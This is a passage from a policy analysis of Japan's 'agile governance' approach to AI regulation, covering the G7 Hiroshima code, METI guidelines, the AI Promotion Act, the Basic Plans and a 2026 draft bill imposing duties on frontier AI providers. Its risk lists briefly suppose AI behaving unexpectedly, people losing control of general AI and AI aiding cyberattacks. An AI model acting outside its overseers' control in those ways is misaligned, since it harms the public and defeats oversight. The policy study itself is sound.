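At Takasaki, the ministers also planned further talks on generative AI, covering governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May, and on 30 October 2023 they published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems.

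The code contains 11 actions, and the first few resemble METI's cycle. Developers should identify and reduce risks before release, then look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after it. They should also publish the system's capabilities and limitations. Their effort should depend on the level of risk.

This is close to METI's inner loop, but the code has less of the outer loop, which revisits the goals. Under the code, developers should keep looking for risks, but the people exposed to those risks have no regular part in deciding how much risk is acceptable. In practice, a developer can set its own threshold, test against it and later change it.

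The G7 called the code a living document, to be reviewed and updated as necessary with input from stakeholders, but set no timetable. A government can therefore decide that an update is unnecessary, or not get round to it, without missing a deadline.

The code also lets each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way, the same flexibility that made agreement possible at Takasaki. But here governments agreed on a list of actions that outsiders can compare with a company's conduct. They can check whether a developer has published a system's limitations, for example, but have no comparable way to check whether a government is "agile".

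In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system for the code. Developers can choose to answer a questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, among other subjects. The OECD publishes the answers, and 20 organisations reported in the first round.

The voluntary reporting system resembles METI's proposal that companies "comply and explain", but companies do not have to do either. It helps customers, researchers and regulators compare what developers claim to do. However, companies write the reports themselves, and a company with poor safeguards can choose not to take part. The reports give some information about methods but much less about results, and the code has no sanctions, so it falls short of the OECD's 2021 conditions for non-binding rules.

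Japan presented the process as a way to connect different national approaches. When ministers adopted a statement on its results in December 2023, Nishimura spoke of balancing "innovation and discipline of AI", according to METI. He added that governments were making AI rules at the same time, so Japan wanted their frameworks to work together. At the time, METI and the communications ministry were drafting guidelines for businesses in Japan.

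### G7 language after 2023

Later G7 presidencies chose different priorities. Japan Up Close (2024) reported that ministers meeting in Italy from 13 to 15 March 2024 discussed AI in industry and government, supply chains, digital development in Africa and support for the Hiroshima process. In their declaration (G7, 2024), the ministers said they wanted to build on what existing rules for data flows had in common. They promised to engage broadly with partners and stakeholders and stressed the private sector's role in innovation.

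A later meeting under the Italian presidency covered digital identity and other shared public systems. According to the Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital*, Japan emphasised data sharing and data governance. In June 2025, under Canada's presidency, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity that focused on helping governments and smaller companies adopt AI.

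The G7 digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026. The Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026) lists four priorities: secure AI, AI adoption for economic growth, the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector, and the safety of children online. The agency's summary does not use the term "agile governance".

| Date | Text or meeting | Closest idea to agile governance |
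|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Takasaki declaration | Names it directly |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | Risk-based action and a code open to revision |
| March 2024 | Ministers' meeting in Italy | Common ground between existing rules, and broad engagement |
| Later in 2024 | Technology and digital ministers' meeting | Different identity systems that can work together |
| June 2025 | Leaders' statement on AI | Wider adoption, which overlaps with METI's aim of supporting innovation |
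| May 2026 | Ministers' meeting in Paris | No direct equivalent among the four priorities |

The most durable idea has been that countries can keep different rules and still make them work together. METI shared this aim, but it is also a common aim of diplomacy among governments that disagree. It does not depend on METI's cycle, since a country can pursue it with rules that hardly ever change.

According to the 2026 summary, the Digital Agency's vice-minister, Tomiyasu, presented Japan's guideline on how government bodies should buy and use generative AI in Paris, and promoted it as a model for other countries. Tomiyasu also described Data Free Flow with Trust as a key concept behind all four priorities. Agile governance may have come up too, since a summary omits much of what participants discuss. But Data Free Flow with Trust had an organisation to keep it on the agenda. By March 2024,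 its experts were meeting under the OECD, and the G7 had asked for regular progress reports. At Takasaki, the G7 did not assign agile governance to an organisation or ask for reports on it.

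## How Japan applied the model to AI, and whether it served to justify voluntary rules

The G7 let each government choose between binding and voluntary rules, and Japan had made its choice on AI well before it took over the presidency. In July 2021, METI published its second report on agile governance and a separate report on AI governance. The AI report concluded that "legally-binding horizontal requirements for AI systems are deemed unnecessary at the moment". Horizontal requirements are those that apply to every industry.

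### The 2021 decision against a general AI law

According to Habuka's paper for CSIS, METI reasoned that regulation struggles to keep up with AI and that detailed, fixed rules could stifle innovation. METI therefore wanted the government to respect companies' voluntary efforts and support them with non-binding guidance, which officials would keep updating in discussion with everyone concerned. Habuka presented this approach as agile governance.

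This is a good argument against detailed rules, but a weaker one against the goal-based rules METI had proposed a year earlier. A law could, for example, have required companies that use AI to select borrowers or job applicants to prevent unlawful discrimination and keep evidence of how they did so. That duty would not tie companies to a particular technique, and by METI's own reasoning it would become outdated slowly. In 2021 METI kept the guidelines from its 2020 design but added no new legal goals for them to serve.

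Some older laws already set goals for companies that used algorithms. Firms that use algorithms for high-speed securities trading have to register with the government, manage their risks and keep records. Japan's competition authority studied whether pricing algorithms could lead to cartels, and concluded that existing law covered most of the problem. METI's decision left Japan without a general AI law, but companies still had to obey the laws of their own industries.

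### One set of guidelines for business

METI then published guidelines on putting the government's 2019 AI principles into practice. They explained how a company could follow the agile governance cycle to set up its AI governance and keep revising it. In April 2024 METI and the communications ministry merged their earlier guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business. These have separate parts for companies that develop AI, build it into services, or use it. All three groups share ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency.

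The ministries issued a minor update in November 2024, version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Each ministry has its own expert panel for the work, and both hired the consulting firm PwC to help, according to the communications ministry's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026). Two substantial revisions in two years is fast compared with most legislation.

The best figures on how many firms use the guidelines come from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果 概要* (2026), which covers 120 responses from 112 companies surveyed in October and November 2025. Of these responses, 81% came from departments that knew of the guidelines, and 46% from departments that had used them in AI governance work. Only 35% reported that the whole company shared or used them. Companies mostly used the guidelines to write internal rules and identify their main risks, or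 shared them as a reference. One company reviews its checklists and AI governance arrangements each time the ministries revise the guidelines, which is how METI's cycle should work.

These figures measure awareness and use, not how many companies follow the recommendations, and they probably overstate awareness among Japanese firms as a whole. The ministry surveyed members of five industry bodies, including the AI Governance Association, a group of companies interested in this subject. That association was not among the three bodies surveyed a year earlier, so the small rise in awareness from 79% may only reflect a different sample. Only ten responses came from AI developers.

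### How Japan approached binding rules in 2024 and turned back

Japan came close to regulating the most powerful AI models in 2024. In a public interview transcribed in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), Habuka recalled that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party and the Cabinet Office published papers recommending regulation of large foundation models, the general-purpose models that many AI services run on. The United States had recently ordered developers of very large models to report on their training, and the EU was adopting its AI Act.

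That July, the government set up an expert panel, the AI Policy Study Group, to consider whether Japan needed legislation. Its interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (4 February 2025), recommended a light law. The panel wanted the government to respect companies' initiative and to regulate by law only the problems it could not expect voluntary efforts to address.

The panel compared three options. Laws with penalties are easier to enforce, but they can hold back an industry, and legislators need time to define exactly what the laws forbid. Guidelines are quick to change and do less harm to innovation, but they depend on companies' cooperation. The third option was a law without penalties, which the panel thought would still put some pressure on companies, including foreign ones, by writing their duties into a statute.

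The panel also suggested that Japanese companies take legal compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them hesitate more than necessary to develop AI products. This is plausible for a cautious Japanese manufacturer, but the panel also observed that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, and it gave no reason to expect the same caution from them. The argument therefore applies least to the companies that a law on powerful models would mainly affect.

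To show what existing law covers, the panel listed 14 risks with the main laws that apply to each. Police and prosecutors had already used ordinary criminal law against people who made sexual deepfakes of celebrities, wrote a computer virus with generative AI, or used an AI-generated woman to defraud victims. The laws listed for some other risks offer less protection. For the risk that someone absorbed in conversations with an AI takes their own life, the only law listed is Japan's general act on suicide prevention. The panel wrote "none" for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks.

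The public seemed to want more regulation. The panel cited a survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought current rules were enough to use it safely. The survey did not settle what form regulation should take, but it makes it harder to argue that the light-touch law responded to public demand.

Habuka gave three reasons for the retreat from the 2024 proposals. Experts still found it hard to identify the risks of advanced models and assess their safety. Other governments had become less keen on regulation, especially after President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. The ruling coalition had also lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made major legislation harder to pass. Only the first reason concerns how well a rule would work; the other two are political, and a government could give them for dropping almost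 any bill.

### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. It took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the law. The government's summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, describes it as a legal system "aiming to be a global model".

Most of the Act is about the government itself. The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes every minister and is chaired by the prime minister. The headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan for the Cabinet to approve. This deals with the divided oversight that METI had criticised in 2020.

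Article 7 sets out companies' main duties. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), companies are "to endeavor" to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with government measures. The law firm One Asia Lawyers Group noted in *日本の AI 法制* (2026) that Article 7 is in substance the only one of the Act's 28 articles addressed to companies, and that the Act has no penalties. In CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, Habuka described the duties as legally non-binding.

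Two other articles matter for safety. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms, which it did on 19 December 2025. Under Article 16, the government must study AI trends and analyse cases where misuse of AI has harmed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance and advice, provide information or take "other necessary measures". The Act does not specify those measures, and it gives officials no power to search a company's premises or order it to hand over documents.

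Another law firm, Oh-Ebashi (2025), noted that policymakers had discussed publishing the names of companies that do not cooperate, but had not created a formal procedure for doing so. Officials might still be able to name a company when they inform the public about an incident. But without a procedure, companies can't know when they would be named, so the threat has less effect.

The Act also has a review clause, which requires the government to examine how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and then to take any measures it finds necessary. The clause sets no deadline, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government is late.

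The goals in the Act, including competitiveness, transparency and international leadership, are for national policy, and companies are asked to help achieve them. The Act is therefore not a goal-based law of the kind METI proposed in 2020.

### The Basic Plan and its early revision

The Cabinet approved the Cabinet Office's first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) on 23 December 2025. In it, the government made "agile response" one of three principles and promised to revise the plan every year in principle. It published a draft revision six months later, on 19 June 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) linked the early revision to rapid advances in AI and the growing risk of cyberattacks. The government drafted the revision with models such as Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, in mind.

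The Cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July. The table compares the parts of each plan that are closest to METI's model. Its sources are the first plan and the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026).

| Subject | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agile working | A plan–do–check–act cycle | The same cycle, now as part of "responsible agile governance" |
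| The AI Promotion Act | Carry it out | Carry it out and keep reviewing the Act itself |
| Article 16 studies | Study deepfakes and other misuse | Conduct the studies "in a more agile manner" |
| AISI, which evaluates AI models | Roughly double the staff at once | Hire more technical specialists and evaluate frontier models, with no staff target |
| People harmed by AI | Consider rules on civil liability | Expand public advice services and help companies handle complaints |
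| Measures of success | "Appropriate benchmarks", not specified | The same promise, word for word |

The second plan was a real change of policy. The first had mentioned cyberattacks among many other risks, while the second set out a programme to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in critical government systems, warn operators of essential services, and have AISI test what new models can do in cyberattacks. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026), the plan also called for work with foreign governments and AI developers to strengthen Japan's capabilities.

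### Goals, monitoring, disclosure and revision

The government came closest to setting measurable goals when it planned to spread the use of AI. Azernews' *Tokyo targets major leap in AI use* (2025) reported that an early draft of the first plan aimed to raise the share of people using AI from 26.7% to 50% and eventually 80%. Both that article and TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025) reported that the draft also aimed to attract about ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) in private investment. The English translation of the adopted plan contains none of these targets, which would have measured AI use and investment rather than whether the AI is safe.

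The government monitored the promotion of AI much more closely than its risks. In the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, 68.9% of Japanese respondents said their company had a policy of using generative AI, up from 49.7% a year earlier but still below the United States, Germany and China. Officials also counted the old rules they were removing, such as requirements for a person to inspect something by eye. By the end of May 2025 they had revised 7,983 of 8,162, or 98%, according to Habuka. The governance chapters of the two plans contain no comparable figures for AI accidents, complaints or companies that follow the guidelines.

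Some of this difference is understandable, because deleted rules are easier to count than prevented accidents. But officials could have started with simple numbers, such as how many incidents they studied under Article 16, how many companies they advised and how many changed a product as a result.

Companies disclosed little, because the Act does not require them to publish anything about their AI systems. METI had wanted every company to "comply and explain", but few companies in the 2025 survey treated explanation as a priority. When asked to choose up to five aspects of AI governance that mattered most to them, 67 chose security and six chose explaining how far they follow the guidelines' principles.

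Japan did best at revising its rules. It changed both the guidelines and the Basic Plan, and brought the plan's revision forward when the technology changed. In the second plan, the government also used evidence, acknowledging that Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment during 2025. But it did not report what companies had done about risks since the first plan, or whether the voluntary approach had changed their behaviour. METI's cycle requires that evidence for deciding whether a rule should stay voluntary.

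The government also departed from METI's wording in both plans, defining agile response as a plan–do–check–act cycle without METI's outer loop. The second plan's promise to review the AI Promotion Act goes further than this definition, since it allows the government to reconsider whether companies should have binding duties. But the government promised only a mechanism to encourage ministries to review their own rules and guidelines "voluntarily".

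### The charge that "agile" became a name for not regulating

According to this criticism, agile governance gives a government a respectable reason to avoid binding rules for as long as it likes. Officials can argue that it is too early to regulate a new technology, or that any law would soon be out of date if the technology is developing quickly. Because the model treats every rule as provisional, having no rule looks provisional too. Suga of METI had voiced a similar fear in 2021.

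Habuka's own history of the policy partly supports this criticism. In the 2025 interview, Habuka said that Japan's approach to AI had not changed dramatically since about 2016. It rested on promoting AI, regulating sector by sector, and flexible cooperation that relied heavily on guidelines. METI did not name its model "agile governance" until 2021. On this account, Japan already preferred a light approach, and the model later supplied a theory for it rather than leading Japan to conclude that AI rules should be voluntary.

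Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo gave a more mixed assessment in the journal *Risk Sciences*. Its publisher, KeAi Publishing, summarised their study in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* in October 2026. They argued that Japan worried mainly about what it would lose by leaving AI unused, given its ageing population and shortage of workers. They also thought that voluntary rules can constrain companies in Japan, where ministries have long steered business with informal advice and companies care about compliance and reputation.

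Wang and Yokoyama saw two dangers in this approach. The first is that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare events with very large effects. Concern for its reputation may be enough to make a company fix a biased hiring tool once complaints accumulate, but it does less to make the company spend heavily on preventing a disaster that has never happened. The second is that a law designed to promote AI may make it harder to introduce regulation later. Ministries and companies adapt their work and budgets to spreading AI, and anyone who wants binding rules then has to argue against the purpose of the law.

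They also found that promoting AI had limited success, even judged by its own goals. Personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act, but small firms remained as far behind large ones in using AI as before. But they credited the yearly revision of the Basic Plan with letting the government adjust without reopening the law, and pointed out that it had survived a change of prime minister.

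The sharpest political criticism came in August 2026. On 18 August an expert panel approved the government's draft principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The principles have no legal force and no penalties. *Shimbun Akahata*, the newspaper of the opposition Japanese Communist Party, called them gutted regulation in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026) and thought they strongly reflected what business wanted.

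Companies are asked to publish an outline of their training methods and data, answer copyright holders who are taking legal action, and answer users who want to check where an AI output came from. They should also avoid collecting data from pirate sites. A company that accepts the principles announces this on its website and notifies the government. It then either follows each principle or explains why it can't. The government publishes a list of these companies.

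This is closer to METI's model than most of Japan's earlier work on AI, because the public can see which companies have signed up and compare their explanations. Yet an artist whose work a company used without permission gains little if that company never signs. Companies that do sign can still withhold sensitive information. *Akahata* is a party newspaper and not a neutral source, but its description of the lack of penalties is accurate.

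### The replies

Habuka's main answer is that Japan already has binding rules. If a company's use of AI breaks privacy, copyright or safety law, the regulator can punish it under that law. Habuka explained in the second CSIS paper that Japan and the EU ask companies for much the same precautions, but EU authorities can act because a company failed to take them, while enforcement in Japan depends on whether harm has occurred.

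Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applicants and never tests it for bias. The EU's AI Act treats such systems as high-risk and requires the provider to manage the risks and document the system, so failing to do this can itself be an offence. In Japan, the company has ignored a guideline, and officials have to wait until it breaks labour or privacy law before they can act. That may be enough if applicants can discover and prove the discrimination, but it works poorly for harms that are hard to detect or impossible to reverse.

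Guidelines can also help people apply binding law. In April 2026 the government issued guidance on how civil liability applies to the use of AI. The Japan Association of New Economy, the business group that had complained about the short Basic Plan consultation, cited a passage on legal services, under which an AI that gives legal analysis without a lawyer's judgement may count as the unauthorised practice of law. That offence already existed, and companies can use the guidance to see where it may apply.

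One bill came closer to METI's original design. It would let companies share personal data without consent if they use the data only to produce statistics, which includes some AI development. It would also introduce financial penalties for companies that break the conditions. The bill had yet to pass when the association commented in June 2026. It shows that the government was willing to combine more freedom for companies with sanctions in a field with an established regulator.

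A second reply is that reputation makes voluntary rules effective in Japan. Habuka noted that companies there have dropped AI projects after public criticism, mostly over privacy, even when the projects were not necessarily illegal. Habuka also agreed with the American interviewer's suggestion that Japanese firms often follow government encouragement more readily than American ones, and added that they may even be "too compliant". Habuka directs the AI Governance Association, so this is the view of someone who works with companies that take AI governance seriously. One Asia Lawyers Group likewise told its readers that it would be a mistake to ignore the guidelines just because the Act lacks penalties.

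But concern for reputation restrains a company only when the public finds out what it has done. A government that relied on reputation would need strong disclosure rules, and Japan's rules on AI disclosure were weak. A foreign developer whose customers are mostly elsewhere also has less reason to care about its reputation in Japan.

The third reply, that detailed law becomes outdated quickly, has better evidence. Several governments had defined the most dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. Japan's expert panel was sceptical of this approach because some powerful AI no longer needed to be very large. In January 2025, while the panel was finishing its report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model with a reputation for low cost. Habuka said the release had almost no effect on the final text because the panel had already rejected rules based on size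 alone. A Japanese law with a fixed threshold might have needed amendment almost immediately.

This is a reason to avoid fixed technical thresholds, but it does not justify having no duties. Parliament could have required companies to report serious accidents or answer investigators' questions. Neither duty depends on deciding how large a model must be to count as dangerous, so DeepSeek's release of its model would not have made them outdated.

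### How far the charge holds

The record up to mid-2026 does not support the claim that Japan used agile governance to disguise its aims. The government called its law an act to promote AI, said openly that it wanted Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world, and gave labour shortages as one of its reasons. It also revised its guidelines and national plan, and committed to reviewing the Act within 14 months of its passage.

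The record does support the narrower charge that the government called its policy agile while leaving out the parts of METI's model that would have constrained companies. It set no binding safety goal for AI across industries, required no public explanations and did not measure whether voluntary rules worked. It also kept no specific sanction in reserve, so it fell short of the OECD's conditions for voluntary rules. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told parliament in early 2025 that the government would begin with guidance and take stricter measures if necessary. But there was no agreement on what evidence would show that stricter measures were necessary, so officials could keep concluding that they were not yet needed.

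Agile reasoning was probably not the main cause of these omissions. The preference for voluntary rules predated METI's model, and the retreat in 2024 and 2025 owed much to elections and events abroad. But the model made the result easier to defend, because the government could present a law without penalties as the first round of a cycle. Whether it really was a first round depended on what the government did when voluntary cooperation failed. Later in 2026, companies refused to cooperate with investigations, and the government drafted binding duties for advanced AI.

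## Japan's 2026 draft of binding duties for advanced AI

Three and a half months after the Cabinet adopted its second Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office began drafting legal duties for companies that provide highly capable AI. A new working group first met on 28 October 2026. By 27 November the government had the outline of a bill to amend the AI Promotion Act.

### Thirty days from the first meeting to the outline of a bill

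The working group is part of the government's expert panel on AI strategy. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the group's papers, lists its seven members as three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. As in METI's Study Group, none comes from a consumer organisation or a trade union. The chair, George Shishido, was vice chair of the Study Group and also chairs the new panel on AI liability.

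Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister, told the first meeting that arguing about whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. Members then discussed Article 16 of the Act, the basis for the government's studies and advice. According to the official summary, which does not name the speakers, one member said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some respects but not in others, and that the time might have come to require some disclosure by law. Article 16 also deals with cases in which AI has already infringed people's rights, so members questioned whether officials could use it to ask for a report when they only feared harm. Industry laws did not fill the gap, because they mostly govern the use of AI and not how developers build and test a model.

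Other remarks were more cautious. Members did not want every problem involving AI to be handled under the AI law, and they warned that companies unable to tell whether the law applied to them would hold back. They also feared that duties Japan could not enforce abroad would fall mainly on Japanese firms.

At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials presented a draft that included a duty to take safety measures, reports to the state, a power to recommend measures, and a power to issue orders backed by penalties. Two days earlier, Prime Minister Takaichi had told an international conference that Japan would review the AI law. The group held its third meeting on 18 November by circulating papers. These included a fuller outline, which 日本時事新聞 described the next day. On 27 November the government presented the outline of the bill itself. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to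 Introduce Penalties* (2026), the government aims to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

The panel that recommended the original Act had worked more slowly. It met seven times, heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, and took public comments before completing its interim report, according to the summary by AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会. The 2026 group wrote its outline after two discussions and a hearing with six AI companies. People outside government and industry had little part in setting the bill's scope, though the Diet still has to examine it. The haste is understandable if officials expect serious AI-aided attacks soon.

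### What the new law would cover

To limit the new duties, officials sorted AI systems by capability and risks by type. Only one of the four resulting combinations is subject to new law.

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set level of capability | New legal duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

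The specified risks, which have become prominent since Japan passed the Act, are that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that AI could behave unexpectedly and seriously disrupt society. The group considered a single law on all AI risks inappropriate. For example, a company that screens job applicants with a very powerful model would have no new duty to test it for bias, because discrimination is not one of the specified risks.

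The duties would fall on companies that provide AI as a service. Officials reasoned that criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what users do, but no industry law covers the providers. A company that builds another firm's model into its own product would probably have lighter duties or none, since the group thought the original provider was better placed to make the model safe. The group also considered exempting specialised services whose design keeps the risk small.

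Foreign services would fall under the law if people in Japan use them to a certain extent. According to Jiji Press, the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

The group had not decided how capable a model must be for the duties to apply, so nobody could yet list the companies affected. It had also discussed models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Anyone can then run a copy, and officials may not be able to identify who made it, which leaves a gap in a law aimed at service providers.

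### Duties, orders and indirect penalties

The outline of 18 November has five parts. Providers must take measures to keep their AI safe from the specified risks. They must report serious harm, and the state may also demand reports. The state may recommend or order safety measures. Companies that violate a reporting duty or an order face penalties. AISI, which already evaluates the safety of AI models, gets a larger role that the outline does not define.

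The group called its penalties "indirect", meaning they punish a company for defying the state after it has provided an unsafe model, rather than for providing the model. The group explicitly preferred these to direct penalties for acts or omissions in developing or using AI.

Suppose a company releases a model that criminals can easily use to break into hospital computers. The company has neglected its duty to take safety measures, but it does not yet face a penalty. When officials hear of the problem, they demand a report. If the company refuses, they can seek a penalty. If it answers, they can recommend a safeguard, such as blocking certain requests, and then order the company to adopt it. If the company then complies, it faces no penalty, even if the attacks have already happened.

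The outline is unclear about two steps in this sequence. Its list of legal provisions attaches penalties to orders, while its explanation mentions companies that do not follow a recommendation. The list also covers reporting duties in general, which could include a company that hides serious harm before anyone asks about it, but the explanation refers only to reports that officials have requested. The second uncertainty matters because if companies face no penalty for hiding harm until officials ask, officials have to learn of it from someone else.

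The indirect approach has a good legal reason behind it. A duty to take safety measures is vague, as goal-based rules usually are, and an order turns it into a specific instruction that a judge can check.

The cost is weaker deterrence. Let q be the chance that officials issue an order, d the chance that the company defies it, and F the fine. The fine that a company should expect for weak safeguards is

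q × d × F.

The company controls d. If it always obeys orders, d is zero and so is the expected fine, however large F is. A higher fine therefore makes companies more likely to obey orders, but does little to make them prevent harm before an order arrives. They have other reasons to prevent it, including their reputation, the cost of changing a product later and possible claims from victims. Those claims depend partly on what the liability panel proposes.

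Like METI's 2022 liability scheme, the 2026 draft reserves its heavy fines for companies that defy the authorities, but it lacks the earlier scheme's provision for compensating victims.

### How large the penalties might be

The outline of 18 November did not specify the type of penalty or a maximum. On 29 November, Faisal (2026) reported in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* that businesses could be fined up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for disobeying orders, and that individuals could receive up to a year in prison. Faisal also reported that officials could inspect the premises of companies with inadequate safety measures.

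These figures are plausible but unconfirmed. Jiji Press reported the planned penalties without giving amounts. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant Strafen für Anbieter von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, described penalties for companies that do not comply with the authorities, which fits the indirect design but does not confirm the figures. The Diet could also change them.

If ¥100 million is right, the fine is small for the companies the government has in mind. The working group's own papers compare foreign laws. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and state laws in the United States, including California's, allow civil penalties of up to $1 million. For a company with a turnover of ¥1 trillion, the EU's percentage would give

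¥1 trillion × 0.03 = ¥30 billion,

or 300 times the reported Japanese maximum. A fine of 0.01% of turnover is hardly the threat that METI had wanted sanctions to be.

The possibility of prison may matter more to managers in Japan, though it would be harder to use against executives abroad. The content of the orders could matter even more. If officials could order a company to suspend its service in Japan, the company might lose access to its customers there if it refused to comply. The outline describes the orders only as concerning safety measures, so it is unclear whether they could include suspending a service.

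### Why the government wanted binding duties

In the outline, the working group wrote that concern had grown since the start of 2026 about AI-aided cyberattacks, terrorism and serious harm from unexpected AI behaviour. It also noted that the EU and California already impose duties on developers and providers. Its third reason was that some companies in Japan had not cooperated with government investigations under Article 16, which reveals more about the voluntary approach than the other two reasons do.

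The group did not name the companies, describe the investigations or say how many requests had failed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the outline whether a company ignored the government altogether or answered most questions and withheld a trade secret.

Even so, the admission should be taken seriously, because the government had designed the Act around cooperation and had no obvious interest in reporting problems with that design. It is also direct evidence against the argument that reputation and a habit of compliance make voluntary rules work in Japan. That argument may still hold for most Japanese firms, since the outline does not indicate whether the uncooperative companies were Japanese or foreign. But a safety system for dangerous models cannot rely on most companies answering, because the company that refuses may be the one with the problem.

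Keeping the names secret also weakened any reputational pressure. The government could have published the names first, an option policymakers had discussed before the Act passed. Because it did not, it is hard to know whether voluntary cooperation had failed or whether the government had used only its mildest methods.

According to Kyodo News, as relayed by IT之家 (2026) in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施*, the government wanted to be able to act against "malicious" companies that refuse to talk after something goes wrong. The outline describes the aim more cautiously, as collecting information quickly when serious harm has occurred or may occur, so that the government can decide what to do.

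The draft is therefore partly about giving officials information that they could not compel companies to provide under the AI Promotion Act. Officials need to know what a model can do, what has gone wrong and which safeguards exist before they can usefully order a company to improve a safeguard. If AISI is to take on the larger role of judging companies' answers, it will also need staff and access to models.

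### What the companies asked for

On 11 November, the group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three foreign ones (Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan). The Cabinet Office asked how they viewed AI's risks, what they did about them, and which binding or voluntary rules they thought necessary. It published papers from four of the companies and withheld those from Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan.

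Anthropic went furthest in supporting regulation. It called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and favoured clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of frontier models. It suggested binding duties that included reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. It also wanted several countries to accept the same model evaluation and report, and asked Japan to count reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards the legal duty.

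Google advised against a "rigid approach" and against duties that apply before a company releases a model. It wanted any mandatory incident reports to be limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan, and to be aligned with existing cyber incident reports. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it publishes its model weights.

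SB Intuitions, which develops Japanese language models, asked the government to request only the information it needs and to protect trade secrets. It also wanted the rules to apply as effectively to services run from abroad, so that Japanese companies would not carry the burden alone.

The table compares the main requests with the outline published a week later.

| Request | Company | Outline of 18 November |
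|---|---|---|
| Binding duties and reports of serious incidents | Anthropic | Both included |
| A risk report every six months | Anthropic | Not among the five parts |
| One evaluation and report accepted across countries | Anthropic | Only a general aim of consistency with foreign rules |
| No duties before release | Google | A duty to take safety measures, with no approval before release among the five parts |
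| Incident reports limited to actual serious harm | Google | Companies report harm that has occurred, but the state also wants information when harm may occur |
| No duplicate reporting | Google | Included as a principle |
| Protection of trade secrets | SB Intuitions | Included as a principle |
| Equal treatment of foreign services | Google and SB Intuitions | Included if people in Japan use the service to a certain extent |

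The outline therefore has much in common with what the companies wanted, especially on paperwork and secrecy, but this does not show that they wrote it. Members had already discussed foreign providers and legal certainty on 28 October, two weeks before the hearing, and officials had prepared their four-part draft before they heard the companies. The companies also disagreed with one another. Anthropic wanted regular reports even if nothing had gone wrong, while Google wanted narrow reporting after harm.

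The consultation was unbalanced because the group asked only the companies that would have to follow the rules, and their competitors, which rules were necessary. In METI's terms, the people exposed to the risk took no part when the group decided which risks justified a legal duty. A hospital that had suffered an AI-aided attack, or an independent security researcher, might have asked for faster reports, public warnings or outside tests.

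### Did Japan abandon agile governance or apply it?

The draft can be read as an admission that agile governance failed. Japan's voluntary approach to AI depended on companies sharing what they knew. Some did not, and the government responded with the traditional tools that METI had wanted to rely on less: duties written by the state, orders from officials and penalties for disobedience.

The timing partly supports this interpretation. The group mostly cited outside events, such as more dangerous models and new foreign laws. Japan's own monitoring produced only the brief remark about Article 16. A government with no theory of agile governance could have reacted to the same events in the same way, as the EU and California had done earlier.

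But this interpretation confuses METI's model with the way Japan first applied it to AI. METI's 2020 design included binding goals, freedom for companies to choose their methods, and effective penalties. The draft sets a binding goal of safety from specified risks and largely lets companies choose their safeguards until officials recommend or order a particular one. This makes it closer to METI's design than the AI Promotion Act was, although its penalties are weaker than METI recommended.

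The government had also planned for revision. In its interim report of February 2025, the expert panel recommended that the government keep examining the legal system for future risks after carrying out the first measures. The Act then included a review clause, and the working group's review followed it. The outline of the bill came about 18 months after the vote on the Act, which is quick for a change from voluntary cooperation to legal duties.

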